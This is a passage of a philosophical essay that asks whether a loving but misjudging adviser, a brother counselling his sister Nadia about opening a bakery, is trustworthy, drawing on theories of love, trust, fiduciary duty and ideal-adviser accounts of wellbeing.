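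It starts from how a benefactor sees the person he helps. He asks what would make her better off, and her own aims matter to him only if they affect that. He therefore treats her as someone good or bad things happen to, and overlooks that she also acts. Adults rightly treat small children this way, and Frankfurt took parents' love for infants as his model. But this treatment suits infants only because they can't yet run their own lives. Nadia can run hers, so a theory of how to love her should not start from infants.

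White then considers a man who is set on a career that is bad for him. His friend recognizes this and has explained it to him, but he hasn't changed his mind. The friend knows that a well-chosen lie, or a threat never to speak to him again, would get him to give up the career and leave him better off. White thinks it would be unloving to lie to him or threaten him, but not to keep trying to persuade him. Similarly, a parent who helps pay off her son's student loans so that he can do the work he wants seems more loving than one who forces him into the career she thinks best, even if she is right. White's explanation is that love responds to a person as what he is, and a person makes choices as well as having a life that can go well or badly.

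The example of the lie is persuasive, but it shows only that a loving friend won't use certain means, which is less than the shared-ends view needs. He might refuse to lie and still have his friend's welfare as his only aim, just as a doctor who wants only to cure her patients may refuse to trick them into treatment. Darwall would say that respect, not care, rules out the lie. White replies that a friend who lies is less loving, not just less respectful, and many people who discovered such a lie would feel the same. But even if White is right, the other person's choices might limit what a loving friend does without determining his aim.

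The example of the loans comes closer, because the parent helps with her son's project. But this help can also count as promoting his welfare, if succeeding at what one cares about is part of living well. Pruss counts among a person's goods acting well, not being deceived, and succeeding in those ends that it is appropriate for someone who loves her to promote. On this view, Nadia's brother benefits her by helping with the bakery, even if running it leaves her tired and poor.

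To separate the two views, we need a case in which pursuing an aim leaves a person worse off, however broadly we count what she gains. White mentions dying for a cause. For a smaller example, suppose Nadia spends her Sundays baking for a shelter and would be better off overall if she slept. She knows this and thinks the shelter is worth it. A brother who cared only about her welfare would want her to stop, while a brother who shared her aims would bring her flour. Most people would find the second brother more loving, which is probably the best evidence that love involves more than concern for welfare. In *Challenges of Beneficence*, Herman makes the related proposal that helping people in general should engage with their ends rather than meet their needs.

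But the shelter example doesn't show that welfare is unimportant. According to White, Ebels-Duggan holds that a person's wellbeing gives someone who loves her no reasons at all. White leaves that question open, which seems wise. The brother with the flour may also worry that Nadia looks ill, and that worry doesn't make him less loving.

### Aims that are bad for the person who has them

Suppose Nadia wants to keep a boyfriend who humiliates her. Someone who shared that aim would want the relationship to last and might help her placate him. This looks like a failure of love. Defenders of the shared-ends view have two replies. First, her brother defers only partly to her judgement, so he need not adopt an end he can see is worthless. Second, many ends serve other ends. If Nadia stays because she wants someone to love her, her brother can share that wish and point out that this man doesn't love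 her.

These replies work less well if her welfare gives her brother no reasons. He could then tell Nadia that the relationship isn't worth having, or that it doesn't give her what she wants, but he could not urge her to leave because it is hurting her, which is the first thing many loving brothers would say. Partial deference also brings back his own judgement, because he has to decide which of her ends are too bad to share. If he thinks bakeries are folly, he may refuse to share her aim of running one. Partial deference protects Nadia only if he shares all her ends except the plainly bad ones, including those he would not have chosen.

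It may also be possible to love someone without sharing many of her aims. In *A Minimalist Account of Love*, Lustila revives the view of the English philosopher Damaris Masham (d. 1708) that love is the pleasure people take in another person's existence as a separate being. Someone can love a friend in this way while avoiding joint projects with him and disagreeing with many of his choices. Ebels-Duggan's later work, which Lustila discusses, comes closer to Velleman's view by describing love as an appreciation of another's personhood.

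Some people can't choose their aims well. White accepts that one should override the choices of a profoundly depressed person who has no regard for his own wellbeing. Darwall's depressed man, who would rather sleep than go out, is a harder case, because he may be quite able to decide how to spend an evening, even if he decides badly. His friends would not be doing him a kindness by sharing his aim of staying in bed, but they could perhaps share the aims he has when he is well.

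The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) defends a similar approach to people who temporarily can't decide for themselves, for example during a psychotic episode. On its account, to love someone is to know deeply who she is and to care that her life continue in the way she wants, so a relative should try to decide as she would. The relatives in the surrogate studies tried something like this when they predicted patients' wishes, and they were often wrong. The approach also doesn't help a man who has been depressed since adolescence. He may have no healthier aims for his friends to recover, so they would have to fall back on what is good for him.

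Infants raise a similar difficulty. A baby has hardly any aims to share, yet few people love anyone as much as parents love their babies. White can treat infants as an exception, because the argument is about how to love an adult well, but then love for babies and love for adults seem to be different things. Bagley could accept that, since he argues there are several kinds of love, each with its own way of valuing a particular person.

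Stern and Watts give a reason to doubt this. Adults also depend on one another, for consolation and sometimes for survival, and a person's needs don't stop mattering to her parents when she turns eighteen. Perhaps they keep loving her in the same way but gradually give her decisions more weight.

### Aiming at her good without taking over

Løgstrup thought that someone who did whatever another person asked would be making life easier for himself, by flattering her and avoiding an argument, rather than caring for her. Nadia's friend, who praises every plan, fits this description well. But he doesn't share her aims either. If he had taken up the bakery as an aim of his own, he would want it to succeed and would have asked about the lease.

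Løgstrup also saw that people could use this thought as an excuse for imposing their own idea of a good life. Stern and Watts set out his answers. People often agree about what is good for someone, so a person who finds a stranger having a heart attack in the street need not agonise over whether the stranger would consider treatment good. Where people disagree, a helper goes wrong if he treats his idea of the good as a cause to promote, because he then loses interest in the person he is helping. Even if her wellbeing depends on him, her will remains her own, and he must not take over her responsibilities. He should talk the disagreement through with her and accept that he may be mistaken.

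The heart attack example doesn't help much with Nadia's brother, because he disagrees with her about careers, not medical emergencies. The other answers are more useful, since they lead to a version of the benefactor view that rules out the lie and the threat. They have more trouble with the shelter, because restraint would keep the brother from hiding Nadia's alarm clock on a Sunday but would not give him a reason to bring flour.

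### Loving what is bad for her

The brother may really be worried about Nadia's temperament. Suppose she has always thrown herself into things, is proud of it, and has lost sleep and money because of it. In *Love In Spite Of*, Matthes asks how to love someone when part of her identity is bad for her. By identity, Matthes means the description under which she values herself. Love should respond to that identity and also include concern for her wellbeing. These requirements can conflict, because it seems callous to love a friend for something that harms him, such as his complete lack of self-esteem.

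Matthes first considers an uncle who is proud of his racism but otherwise thoughtful and lovable. Matthes assumes that racism is bad for the uncle as well as for other people, and concludes that the uncle's family should love him in spite of it. This means that they refuse to count his racism among their reasons for loving him, and accept that they don't love him for everything he is.

Matthes argues that if a disability is bad for someone only for social reasons, loving her for who she is and wanting her to do well both favour embracing it. Even if the disability is bad in itself, Matthes gives priority to the person's identity and separates the disability from the harm it can cause, so those who love her can embrace the disability while trying to prevent the harm.

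Nadia's boldness is not a moral failing, so in this respect it is more like the disability than the racism, though she could probably change it more easily. If her brother treated it the same way, he would stop trying to make her cautious and try to limit the damage instead. He might suggest that she cap how much of her savings she puts in and hire a second baker so that she can sleep. He could do this and still believe that her life would have been easier if she were more timid.

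### What her brother should say

White's example concerns a man who has already chosen his career, whereas Nadia is still deciding whether to choose hers, so her brother has no settled decision to support. He can share the aims she already has, such as working for herself and not being poor at seventy, and help her see which plan would serve them. But if her aims favor different plans, he can't work out what to recommend just by sharing them all.

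On Frankfurt's account, Nadia's adviser has reason to recommend whatever he thinks will make her life go best. He thinks that means staying at the school, so he tells her to stay and, because he is devoted to her, keeps telling her. His misjudgement matters most on this account, because it determines what he tries to bring about, and loving her more only makes him try harder. On Velleman's account, he has reason to look at her and listen, but no particular recommendation to make. He may then notice her boredom before he brings up the pension. If he followed Løgstrup, he would say plainly that he thinks she should stay, explain why, and ask what he has missed. He might still be wrong, but Nadia would know his reasons and could answer them.

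If he shares her aims, he asks what she wants from her working life and tells her what he thinks stands in the way. If she then chooses the bakery, he helps her make it work, for example by painting the shopfront. He may still believe that she would have been better off with a salary, but this need not harm her if he helps anyway.

A mistake about her aims would be more serious. Suppose Nadia wants a small shop where she does the baking herself, but her brother thinks she wants a growing business. He finds an investor and talks her into opening a second branch. Two years later, she manages a staff of twelve and no longer bakes, because her brother worked hard for an aim she never had.

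Even on the shared-ends view, his errors about her welfare can do harm, because most people count living well among their own aims. If Nadia asks whether she would be happy running a bakery and he forecasts five years of despair, he misleads her, however willing he is to help. A false belief about the lease does as much damage as it would on any other view. His conviction that a good life is free of worry matters less, because he would partly defer to Nadia about that and about how much weight to give the three hard years. His overestimate of how much she values security matters more, because it is an error about her aims.

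It seems most plausible that Nadia's aims and her welfare both give her adviser reasons, in which case he has to get both right. She can correct him more easily about her aims because, although she may be confused about what she wants, she usually knows better than he does. She is less able to tell him how happy running a bakery would make her, because she has never run one either.

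## What makes an adviser trustworthy

Nadia's brother tells her how happy she would be running a bakery. Neither of them knows this, so she has to decide whether to trust him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust him to do. Philosophers agree on this but disagree about his motive. Some require goodwill, some think self-interest can be enough, and others think his motive hardly matters. Nobody doubts the brother's goodwill, so the question is how much it counts if his judgement is poor.

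### Goodwill and its limits

Baier's account seems the most favorable to Nadia's brother, since it treats trust as reliance on someone's goodwill. Baier also says that a child can be confident in parents who love her because her good is a good for them too. Their love rules out the suspicion of ill will, though it usually won't make them agree with her about how best to look after her good. Nadia could describe her brother in the same way.

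Baier asks for competence as well as goodwill. She thinks of trusting as letting someone else look after a thing one values, with some freedom to decide how. Even a child sent to post a letter has a little of this freedom, since his mother trusts him to bring the letter home if the box is sealed and not to leave it on the ledge. An adviser has much more, because he chooses which facts to look into, which to mention and how hard to press. Baier holds that we trust people to use this freedom competently and without malice, and that they can fail through incompetence or negligence as well as ill will. In her later Tanner Lectures, trust involves believing in both the goodwill and the competence of the person trusted. The brother therefore can't appeal to her to show that his affection makes him trustworthy.

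She worries more about disguised ill will than about honest mistakes. Someone who trusts a surgeon or a plumber may never notice being cheated. Nadia needn't fear that her brother will cheat her, but she may never notice his honest mistakes either. If she stays at the school on his advice, she will never see how the bakery would have turned out.

Several philosophers have argued that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness. It seems unnecessary because people trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* suggests that it is also insufficient. An employer cares about the women who work for him but sees them through sexist stereotypes. He gives them no hard tasks because he expects such tasks to frustrate them, though they would welcome the challenge. The women may recognise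 that he means well and still not trust him.

How closely this comparison fits the brother depends on why he is wrong. If he has only misread the lease, it is unfair to him. But if he thinks Nadia is too delicate to get up at four in the morning and deal with letters from the bank, he is underestimating her much as the employer underestimates his staff, and she might reasonably stop bringing him her plans.

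### Responding to someone who is counting on you

In 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones added to Baier's account, arguing that a trustworthy person is competent, has goodwill, and is favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. According to the encyclopedia, this competence can include moral skill, such as knowing what honesty or care requires. Nadia's brother would be touched that she had asked him, so he falls short only on competence.

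Jones later dropped the requirement of goodwill. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the requirement excludes the conscientious doctor who doesn't much like her patient. If it also covers benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness, it is just a label for any decent motive. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* instead defines one person as trustworthy with respect to another, in a given area, if she is competent in that area and would treat the other's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Such a reason isn't easily outweighed, though an emergency might be enough. People can respond to this reason out of friendship or professional conscience, but not out of fear, because a frightened person is responding to the threat of punishment and would let the other down if she thought it was safe.

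Jones requires a trustworthy adviser to be both responsive and competent. The brother's love matters because it makes him responsive to Nadia, but it can't make up for a lack of competence.

Nadia's brother also has to understand what she is counting on him for. Jones observes that some people are too quick to think others are counting on them, which makes them meddlesome, while others don't notice when they are being counted on and let people down. Nadia may only have wanted her brother to look for problems in her budget. If he tells her how to live instead, he is answering a question she didn't ask and leaving the problems in her budget unaddressed.

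Jones thinks people usually want something more, which she calls rich trustworthiness. A richly trustworthy person accurately signals what others can count on her for, so she must be a good judge of her own competence. Saying "trust me" is a poor signal, because anyone can say it. People show what they are good for mainly by what they do, and they send signals whether they mean to or not. If Nadia's brother has always managed his own money well, she may assume he is also a good judge of careers. He ought to correct her if he knows she assumes this, even though he never claimed to be one. His certainty misleads her further, since people tend to take certainty as a sign that someone has checked.

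Jones denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, partly because nobody is competent at everything. Being unable to give reliable tax advice is not a moral defect. By the same reasoning, Nadia doesn't insult her brother by concluding that he is a poor judge of careers. He is open to criticism only if he has passed himself off as a good one.

### An interest in keeping the relationship

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that trustworthiness could rest on self-interest. He held that a trustworthy person has his own reasons to take the other person's interests into account, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. The brother easily meets this condition, because he would be miserable if Nadia stopped speaking to him. But he can want to keep her in his life without knowing what her interests are, and wanting this can even make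 him less candid. The friend who praises every plan also wants the friendship to last, and has found that praise helps preserve it.

The encyclopedia's objection to Hardin also concerns an employer, but one with a worse motive. He treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He can keep them by serving most of their interests, and he can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they never find out. Similarly, a brother who only wanted to stay on good terms with Nadia could safely hide the offer of a cheap lease if he was sure she would never hear of it.

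Jones discusses an example that Hardin borrowed from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant named Trifonov and an army officer profit together from army funds while the officer holds his post. When the posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement. He had appeared to respond to the officer's expectations, but he was pursuing his own advantage, which for a while coincided with them.

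Hardin's account fits the consultant better. If the consultant hopes that Nadia will recommend him to her colleagues, he has a reason to give her good advice, provided she can tell good advice from bad. She could judge advice about a burst pipe within an hour, but she might need ten years to judge advice about her career, and by then he may have retired and no longer need her recommendation.

In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2024) lists as a disputed question whether a trustworthy person must be moved by direct concern for the other's interests or whether indirect concern is enough. The answer would matter a great deal for judging the consultant but little for judging the brother, whose concern for Nadia is direct.

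### Taking on no more than one can do

Katherine Hawley's account is the least favourable to an adviser who cares about you but misjudges what is good for you, because on her account his motive doesn't make him more trustworthy. In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), Hawley argues that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Both trusting and distrusting someone to do something involve believing that he has a commitment to do it. You trust him if you also rely on him to meet that commitment, and distrust him if you don't.

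Hawley starts her defence of this view by separating distrust from ill will. We can distrust a careless man who bears us no ill will, and we needn't distrust everyone who does. *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans's review of the book, quotes Hawley's example of an honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she committed. She can't rely on this person for help, but she has no cause to distrust them, because they are open and honest about the campaign.

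A commitment in this sense is a social fact, not a feeling of determination. A guest who has accepted an invitation has a commitment to go to the party even if he would now rather stay at home. Commitments can also arise without a promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats Hawley's example of a woman who relies on a colleague for lunch. At first this is mere reliance, since the colleague has undertaken nothing. But if they enjoy eating together, he describes what he will bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it, she may fairly expect an apology if he turns up without food. Nadia's brother could also acquire a commitment without promising anything. If he has talked through every large decision with her since she was eighteen, and has let her see that he expects to, he can't easily say afterwards that he was only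 chatting.

A person can avoid unfulfilled commitments by keeping the ones he has and declining those he can't keep. Well-meaning people often fail to decline. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes the "terribly nice person" who can't refuse a request, takes on too much and misses her deadlines. Others may be just as nice but overestimate what they can do or how much they know. Hawley thinks many of us are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than we are deliberately dishonest. She also points to Meena Krishnamurthy's work on Martin Luther King Jr., who distrusted white moderates as well as committed racists because he could not count on the moderates to act, even though they might mean well.

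The account covers speech as well as action. Hawley holds that to tell someone something is to promise to speak truthfully, a promise the speaker keeps or breaks in the act of speaking. Like other promises, it requires competence as well as sincerity. When the brother tells Nadia that she would be in despair for five years, he promises to speak truthfully about something he is in no position to know.

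Andrew Kirton objects that people sometimes trust others to act against their commitments. In his example, which the encyclopedia recounts, an enlisted sailor struggles in the water after his ship sinks, while the officers sit fairly safely in lifeboats. The rescuers have a duty to save officers first. The sailor trusts them to ignore that duty, and he feels betrayed when they follow it and nearly let him drown. Similarly, suppose Nadia's brother has promised their mother to talk Nadia out of the bakery, but Nadia trusts him to tell her what he really thinks. If he exaggerates the dangers to keep that promise, she would have reason to feel betrayed. Hawley could answer that the brother was also committed to being truthful with Nadia. That is plausible, but it is harder to find a similar commitment to the sailor.

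### Judging his claims one at a time

The philosopher Onora O'Neill examines how people can tell whom to trust. Her *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* argues that the aim should be for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, rather than simply to trust more. Her *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit* says that this takes evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. It rarely requires judging the whole person. For example, a driver whose car has been damaged by another driver needs to know only whether his account of the accident is true and whether his promise to pay is reliable.

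Nadia's brother easily meets the standards of honesty and motivation, and he is reliable in that he always does what he says he will. She has to find out whether he is competent, which she can do claim by claim. She can check his claim that the school would never rehire her with a phone call. She can test his claim that she would hate the hours by working early shifts in someone else's bakery for a fortnight. She can't test his claim that a life without worry is the best life, but she can ask him to defend it.

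O'Neill remarks that trustworthiness is hard to judge because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. An honest adviser who is mistaken hides nothing, which makes him hard to judge for a different reason. Nadia knows the signs of a liar, such as evasion and a changing story, but her brother shows none of them because he believes what he says. She may therefore accept claims from him that she would have checked if a salesman had made them.

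### The argument against the brother

These philosophers disagree about motives, but nearly all of them think a trustworthy adviser must be competent. A critic of the brother could therefore draw on their views for most of the following argument.

1. Someone who advises Nadia about her life commits himself to being likely enough to be right about what would be good for her.
2. Her brother is not likely enough to be right about this.
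3. Someone who takes on a commitment that he isn't competent to meet is untrustworthy in that matter.
4. Therefore her brother is untrustworthy as an adviser about her life.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the adviser loves the woman he advises, and it would apply equally to an incompetent stranger. The adviser could dispute it at several points.

The brother might say that he promised only to do his honest best. Doctors commit to treating patients, not curing them, and perhaps a brother who gives advice commits only to thinking hard and saying what he believes. This reply has some merit. If giving advice meant promising that it would turn out to be right, as Hawley's view of telling may suggest, a careful adviser would break his word whenever an unlikely event made a sound forecast wrong. The critic's first premise avoids this problem by requiring only that the adviser be likely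 enough to be right.

But we should ask more of an adviser than honest effort. An astrologer might spend a weekend on Nadia's chart and sincerely report that she should resign in March. If she followed the advice and lost her savings, "I did my best" would be a poor reply, because the astrologer had presented the advice as knowledge. An adviser seems to commit himself to having grounds as good as his manner implies. If Nadia's brother says "I'd be scared to do it myself", he commits himself to little more than the truth about his own fear, but if he says "You will regret this for the rest of your life", he commits himself to having good grounds for a prediction about her life. The first premise is too strong for a brother who hedges, but Nadia's brother has never hedged.

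It also matters whether Nadia asked for her brother's advice or he offered it. Hawley gives the example of a colleague who doesn't remind her about a meeting. She has no right to be cross, because the colleague never had an obligation to remind her. Similarly, if Nadia had never asked her brother for career advice and he had never offered any, his ignorance about careers would make him neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy on the subject. He can't use this excuse once he has started ringing every evening to advise her.

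The adviser's next defence is that he is more competent than the critic allows. Competence comes in degrees and varies with the subject. He has known Nadia for 34 years and has seen how she copes with tiredness, debt and difficult customers at the family market stall. He may judge all that well and still be a bad judge of leases. O'Neill also warns that one bad performance can't show that someone is generally untrustworthy, and people with excellent judgement are sometimes wrong.

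This defence works better for some of his errors than for others. His mistake about the school is isolated, and once Nadia has corrected it, the rest of his advice may be sound. But his belief that a good life is a life without worry affects everything he recommends. He would have applied it when she chose a university, and he would apply it if she wanted to marry an actor. If that belief is mistaken, the critic can say that all his advice is biased towards caution, though it will still be right whenever caution is best. Knowing Nadia for 34 years doesn't guarantee much either, since relatives in the surrogate studies often mispredicted one another's wishes.

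We also need a standard for "likely enough." A higher standard seems fair when Nadia could lose her savings than when she is choosing a name for the shop, and the standard also depends heavily on whom else she could ask. Her brother could be the best adviser available to her and still not be good enough to follow blindly.

Finally, he could accept everything up to the conclusion but deny that the conclusion reflects much on him. The critic can agree, since it concerns only one kind of advice and Nadia can still trust him with her secrets. Even about careers, she may not need to distrust him. According to the encyclopedia, choosing not to rely on a busy colleague is not distrust. But if Hawley is right, Nadia does distrust her brother on this matter if she thinks he has committed himself to giving sound advice and she won't rely on him to give it. He will probably find that painful, because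 being distrusted usually hurts, even though simply not being relied on often doesn't.

She could spare him some of the pain by changing what she asks for. If she says, "I don't need you to tell me whether to do it, but I'd like you to read the lease," he has a commitment he can meet.

### Whether he knows his limits

Suppose he knows he is a poor judge of careers. He tells her that he is frightened for her, that he knows nothing about bakeries and that she should talk to someone who does. His opinion is no more likely to be right than before, but he no longer invites her to rely on it. On Jones's account he is signalling accurately, and on Hawley's he has taken on only what he can deliver. He is now trustworthy only about what he thinks and how much he knows.

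The admission has to show in his behaviour. If he says "I could be wrong" and then rings every evening to plead with her, Nadia will reasonably judge him by the calls. He could also be too cautious. Hawley describes this as a vice in which people hedge every statement and never volunteer information in case they are mistaken. A brother who answered every question with "only you can decide" would never mislead Nadia, but he wouldn't help her either. According to *Trustworthiness*, a chapter on the commitment account, friends are committed to taking on further commitments. A brother who has always been close to Nadia may therefore owe her an opinion when she asks for one, even though it would be safer for him not to give it.

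Now suppose that he ought to know his limits but doesn't. He told Nadia that she would hate living in a city, which she loved, and that a friend's café would close within a year, though it is still open. He has forgotten both predictions and is just as certain about the bakery. The critic's argument is most convincing here. He had evidence about his judgement, ignored it, and let Nadia go on thinking that his confidence was worth something. His good intentions are not much of an excuse, because wanting to help her gave him good reason to ask how his earlier advice had turned out.

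In a third version of the story, he could not have known the truth, because the head teacher falsely assured him in writing that the school never rehires. Jones would probably excuse him. She allows that a trustworthy person can fail when something untoward gets in the way, provided the failure casts no doubt on that person's competence. He asked the right person and got a false answer, which could have happened to any careful adviser.

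Another brother might be thoroughly incompetent and have had no chance to discover it, perhaps because nobody has ever told him how his advice turned out and everyone he knows shares his view of risk. It would be harsh to blame him. But his advice is as likely to mislead Nadia as if he had been careless, so she should rely on it no more than if he were to blame.

Nadia's own trust may have been reasonable too. The encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which the evidence supports, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. If every sign suggested that her brother knew what he was talking about, her trust was justified but not well-grounded. She would have no reason to blame herself if she stayed at the school and regretted it.

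### Whether care obliges him to find out

Darwall's view implies that because the brother cares for Nadia, he has a reason to find out what would be good for her, but it is less clear that he has a duty to. An aunt in another country may love Nadia and hope the bakery succeeds, but nobody would say she was obliged to research the price of ovens. The consultant doesn't care for Nadia at all, but he does have a duty to find out, because he has agreed to advise her and she is counting on him. The duty seems to come mainly from giving advice that someone will act on, not from caring.

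If so, the brother can look into the matter or say less, but he can't decently press her for weeks to give up the plan without making two phone calls first. The harder he pushes and the more she stands to lose, the more he ought to check.

Her brother's care still affects how Nadia would judge him for skipping the phone calls. She would think the consultant lazy for skipping them, but with her brother she might wonder whether he was thinking about her at all or only about his own worry. She probably wouldn't feel betrayed, as she would if he had lied, but she could well feel let down that he hadn't made the effort.

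To find out, he should start by asking Nadia. If he questioned her head teacher behind her back or read her bank statements, he would be overstepping, like Baier's babysitter with the purple paint, however useful the information was.

### Loyalty and care in the law

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests in some matter, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. The encyclopedia notes that Baier's goodwill account has influenced writing about fiduciary law, but the law requires more than goodwill. A duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries to put their own or anyone else's interests ahead of the client's. A duty of care requires reasonable diligence and skill, and an adviser can fulfil either duty while breaching the other.

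In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal distinguished carelessness from disloyalty. A solicitor was acting both for a couple buying a house and for the building society lending them most of the money. The society wanted to be sure that the couple were not borrowing elsewhere to complete the purchase. The solicitor told the society that there would be no second mortgage, although he had information that a bank was to have one for a small debt. He had overlooked it, and nobody accused him of dishonesty. The couple later defaulted, and the society lost money when it sold the house. The judges held that the society could claim damages for the solicitor's carelessness, but that he had not been disloyal. Lord Justice Millett said that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best for his master" is not unfaithful.

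English judges use the term "fiduciary duty" only for loyalty and treat carelessness as a separate wrong, while American regulators commonly use it for both loyalty and care. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 interpretation of the law on investment advisers divides their fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires someone who advises ordinary investors to make a reasonable inquiry into their finances, experience and goals. A devoted adviser who recommended an investment without asking about any of these would breach that duty.

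Neither standard requires the adviser to be right. If he made proper inquiries and reasoned as a competent professional would, he has normally done his duty even if the investment fails. But he cannot defend himself by saying he tried his hardest, because the legal test is whether he met the standard of a competent practitioner. Nadia's brother found a similar position fairest, that an adviser must do more than be sincere but does not have to succeed.

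The comparison has limits. The law holds professionals to these standards partly because they offer their skill to the public, often for a fee. Nadia's brother has done neither, so a court is unlikely to hear a complaint about advice he gave her over Sunday lunch. A solicitor who isn't competent to handle a case can also pass it to a colleague, but Nadia has no other brother to turn to. Her brother can still tell her that he is the wrong person to ask about the lease and help her find the right one.

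## What an adviser must know to judge another person's good

A solicitor is the right person to ask about the lease, but it is harder to say who Nadia should ask whether a bakery would be good for her. She knows how she feels about teaching, her brother has known her all her life, the consultant has seen many people leave secure jobs, and a baker who used to teach could tell her what the change was like.

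### What Nadia knows better than anyone

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has. He was arguing against interference by society, which has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and may not fit the case even if they are true. Mill added that nobody else's interest in a person's wellbeing comes close to her own, except where there is strong personal attachment. Nadia's brother could claim that exception for how much he cares about her life, but Mill made no similar exception for how much he knows about it.

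In philosophy, first-person authority is a person's special standing to say what she thinks and feels. Nadia has strong authority when she says that she dreads Monday mornings. Her brother might suspect her of exaggerating, but he has no better source. Her authority is weaker when she says how she would feel after five years in a bakery, because people often predict their own feelings badly.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after winning or losing tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to affect their happiness considerably for about five years. But among former assistant professors who had received their decisions in the past five years, those who had lost were about as happy as those who had won. As a group, the professors expected the decision to matter more than it did, but the comparison can't show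 that any particular professor was wrong, because different people made the forecasts and reported the feelings.

Mill could accept this, since a person can have the best means of knowledge and still make mistakes. In *Who is the expert on your well-being?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova attributes a more extreme view to him, that only the individual is an authority on her own wellbeing. She objects that people who know and care about us can find obvious what we miss about ourselves. This seems true, whether or not Mill would have denied it. Nadia's brother may have noticed long before she did that she is cheerful on the Saturdays when she bakes and silent by Sunday evening.

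### What a fully informed Nadia would want

Desire theorists often say that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Ideal-adviser theories develop this idea by imagining a perfectly informed version of the person who advises the actual one. Railton (2003) gives a well-known theory of this kind, first published in 1986, in *Facts, Values, and Norms*. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, reasons faultlessly about means and ends, and has complete, vivid knowledge of A and her circumstances. On his account, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position.

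The theory is based on what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person, because their needs differ. A fully informed Nadia would not need a month's trial in someone else's bakery, since she would already know how it would go, but she might well want the actual Nadia to try it.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, and would still want him to choose them. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie. On Railton's view, they are good for him because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes merely reflect those facts. A doctor who knew them could give Lonnie good advice without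 thinking about Lonnie-Plus.

Lonnie gradually learns the same lesson without a doctor. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys some 7-Up because he recognises the sign, and he feels better. After several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never know why they help. Railton thinks people learn much of what is good for them in this way. He therefore predicts that they will ordinarily judge their own interests better than other people do, and will improve with experience.

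This supports Mill's claim but limits it. Trial and error works well when the results are quick and obvious, as they are with drinks. Railton allows that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of her most fundamental interests. Nadia has had years of feedback about teaching and none about running a bakery, so she is probably a much better judge of the job she wants to leave than of the one she wants to take.

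### Objections to the ideal adviser

Norlin (1995) reviewed Rosati's 1995 objections to ideal adviser theories. One is that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants, because the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks in order to understand all her options. Suppose a man freely tells his friends their faults. His adviser has to feel how much this hurts them, and may therefore want him to stop. But if the man has no empathy, his adviser's wish may not move him, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't be moved to learn that a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

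Rosati also argues that these theories identify a person with her current motives, though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals can count among her motives. This reply works for a timid woman who already wants to be brave, but it helps less with the man who lacks empathy, because he may not want to develop it.

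Rosati's other main argument is that the idea of an ideal adviser is incoherent. Someone can compare two flavours of ice cream because tasting one leaves her much as she was. But the sort of person who can appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others is different from the sort who can appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference between them.

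In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) also concludes that the approach is unworkable. If the adviser learned about different lives by living them in turn, earlier lives would affect how she experienced later ones. After a life in a modern city, she could not discover what it is like to grow up Amish and know of no alternative. Sobel considers erasing her memory after each life and restoring all her memories at the end, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust her judgement after that. The adviser might also see the actual person's life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and wish for it to end.

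Velleman had raised another difficulty in 1988, discussing Richard Brandt's similar theory. What a person wants may depend on how the facts are presented. If three in ten new bakeries close within three years, Nadia might be put off by hearing that figure but encouraged by hearing that seven in ten stay open. The information is the same, so requiring her to be fully informed doesn't settle which reaction to use in judging what is good for her.

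Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown the ideal adviser to be impossible, and points out that these arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. A more modest theory could rely on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Its defenders could also admit that some lives can't be ranked. If some well-informed versions of Nadia would choose the bakery and others the school, perhaps neither is better for her.

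The modest theory still has trouble with Darwall's depressed man, who already knows that an evening out would be good for him. If learning more facts did not lift his depression, his informed self might also want him to stay in bed, and the theory would then imply that staying in bed was good for him. A defender could stipulate that the ideal adviser is not depressed, or that she cares for the person she advises. The second stipulation would bring the theory close to Darwall's own.

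### Why a real adviser struggles to apply the standard

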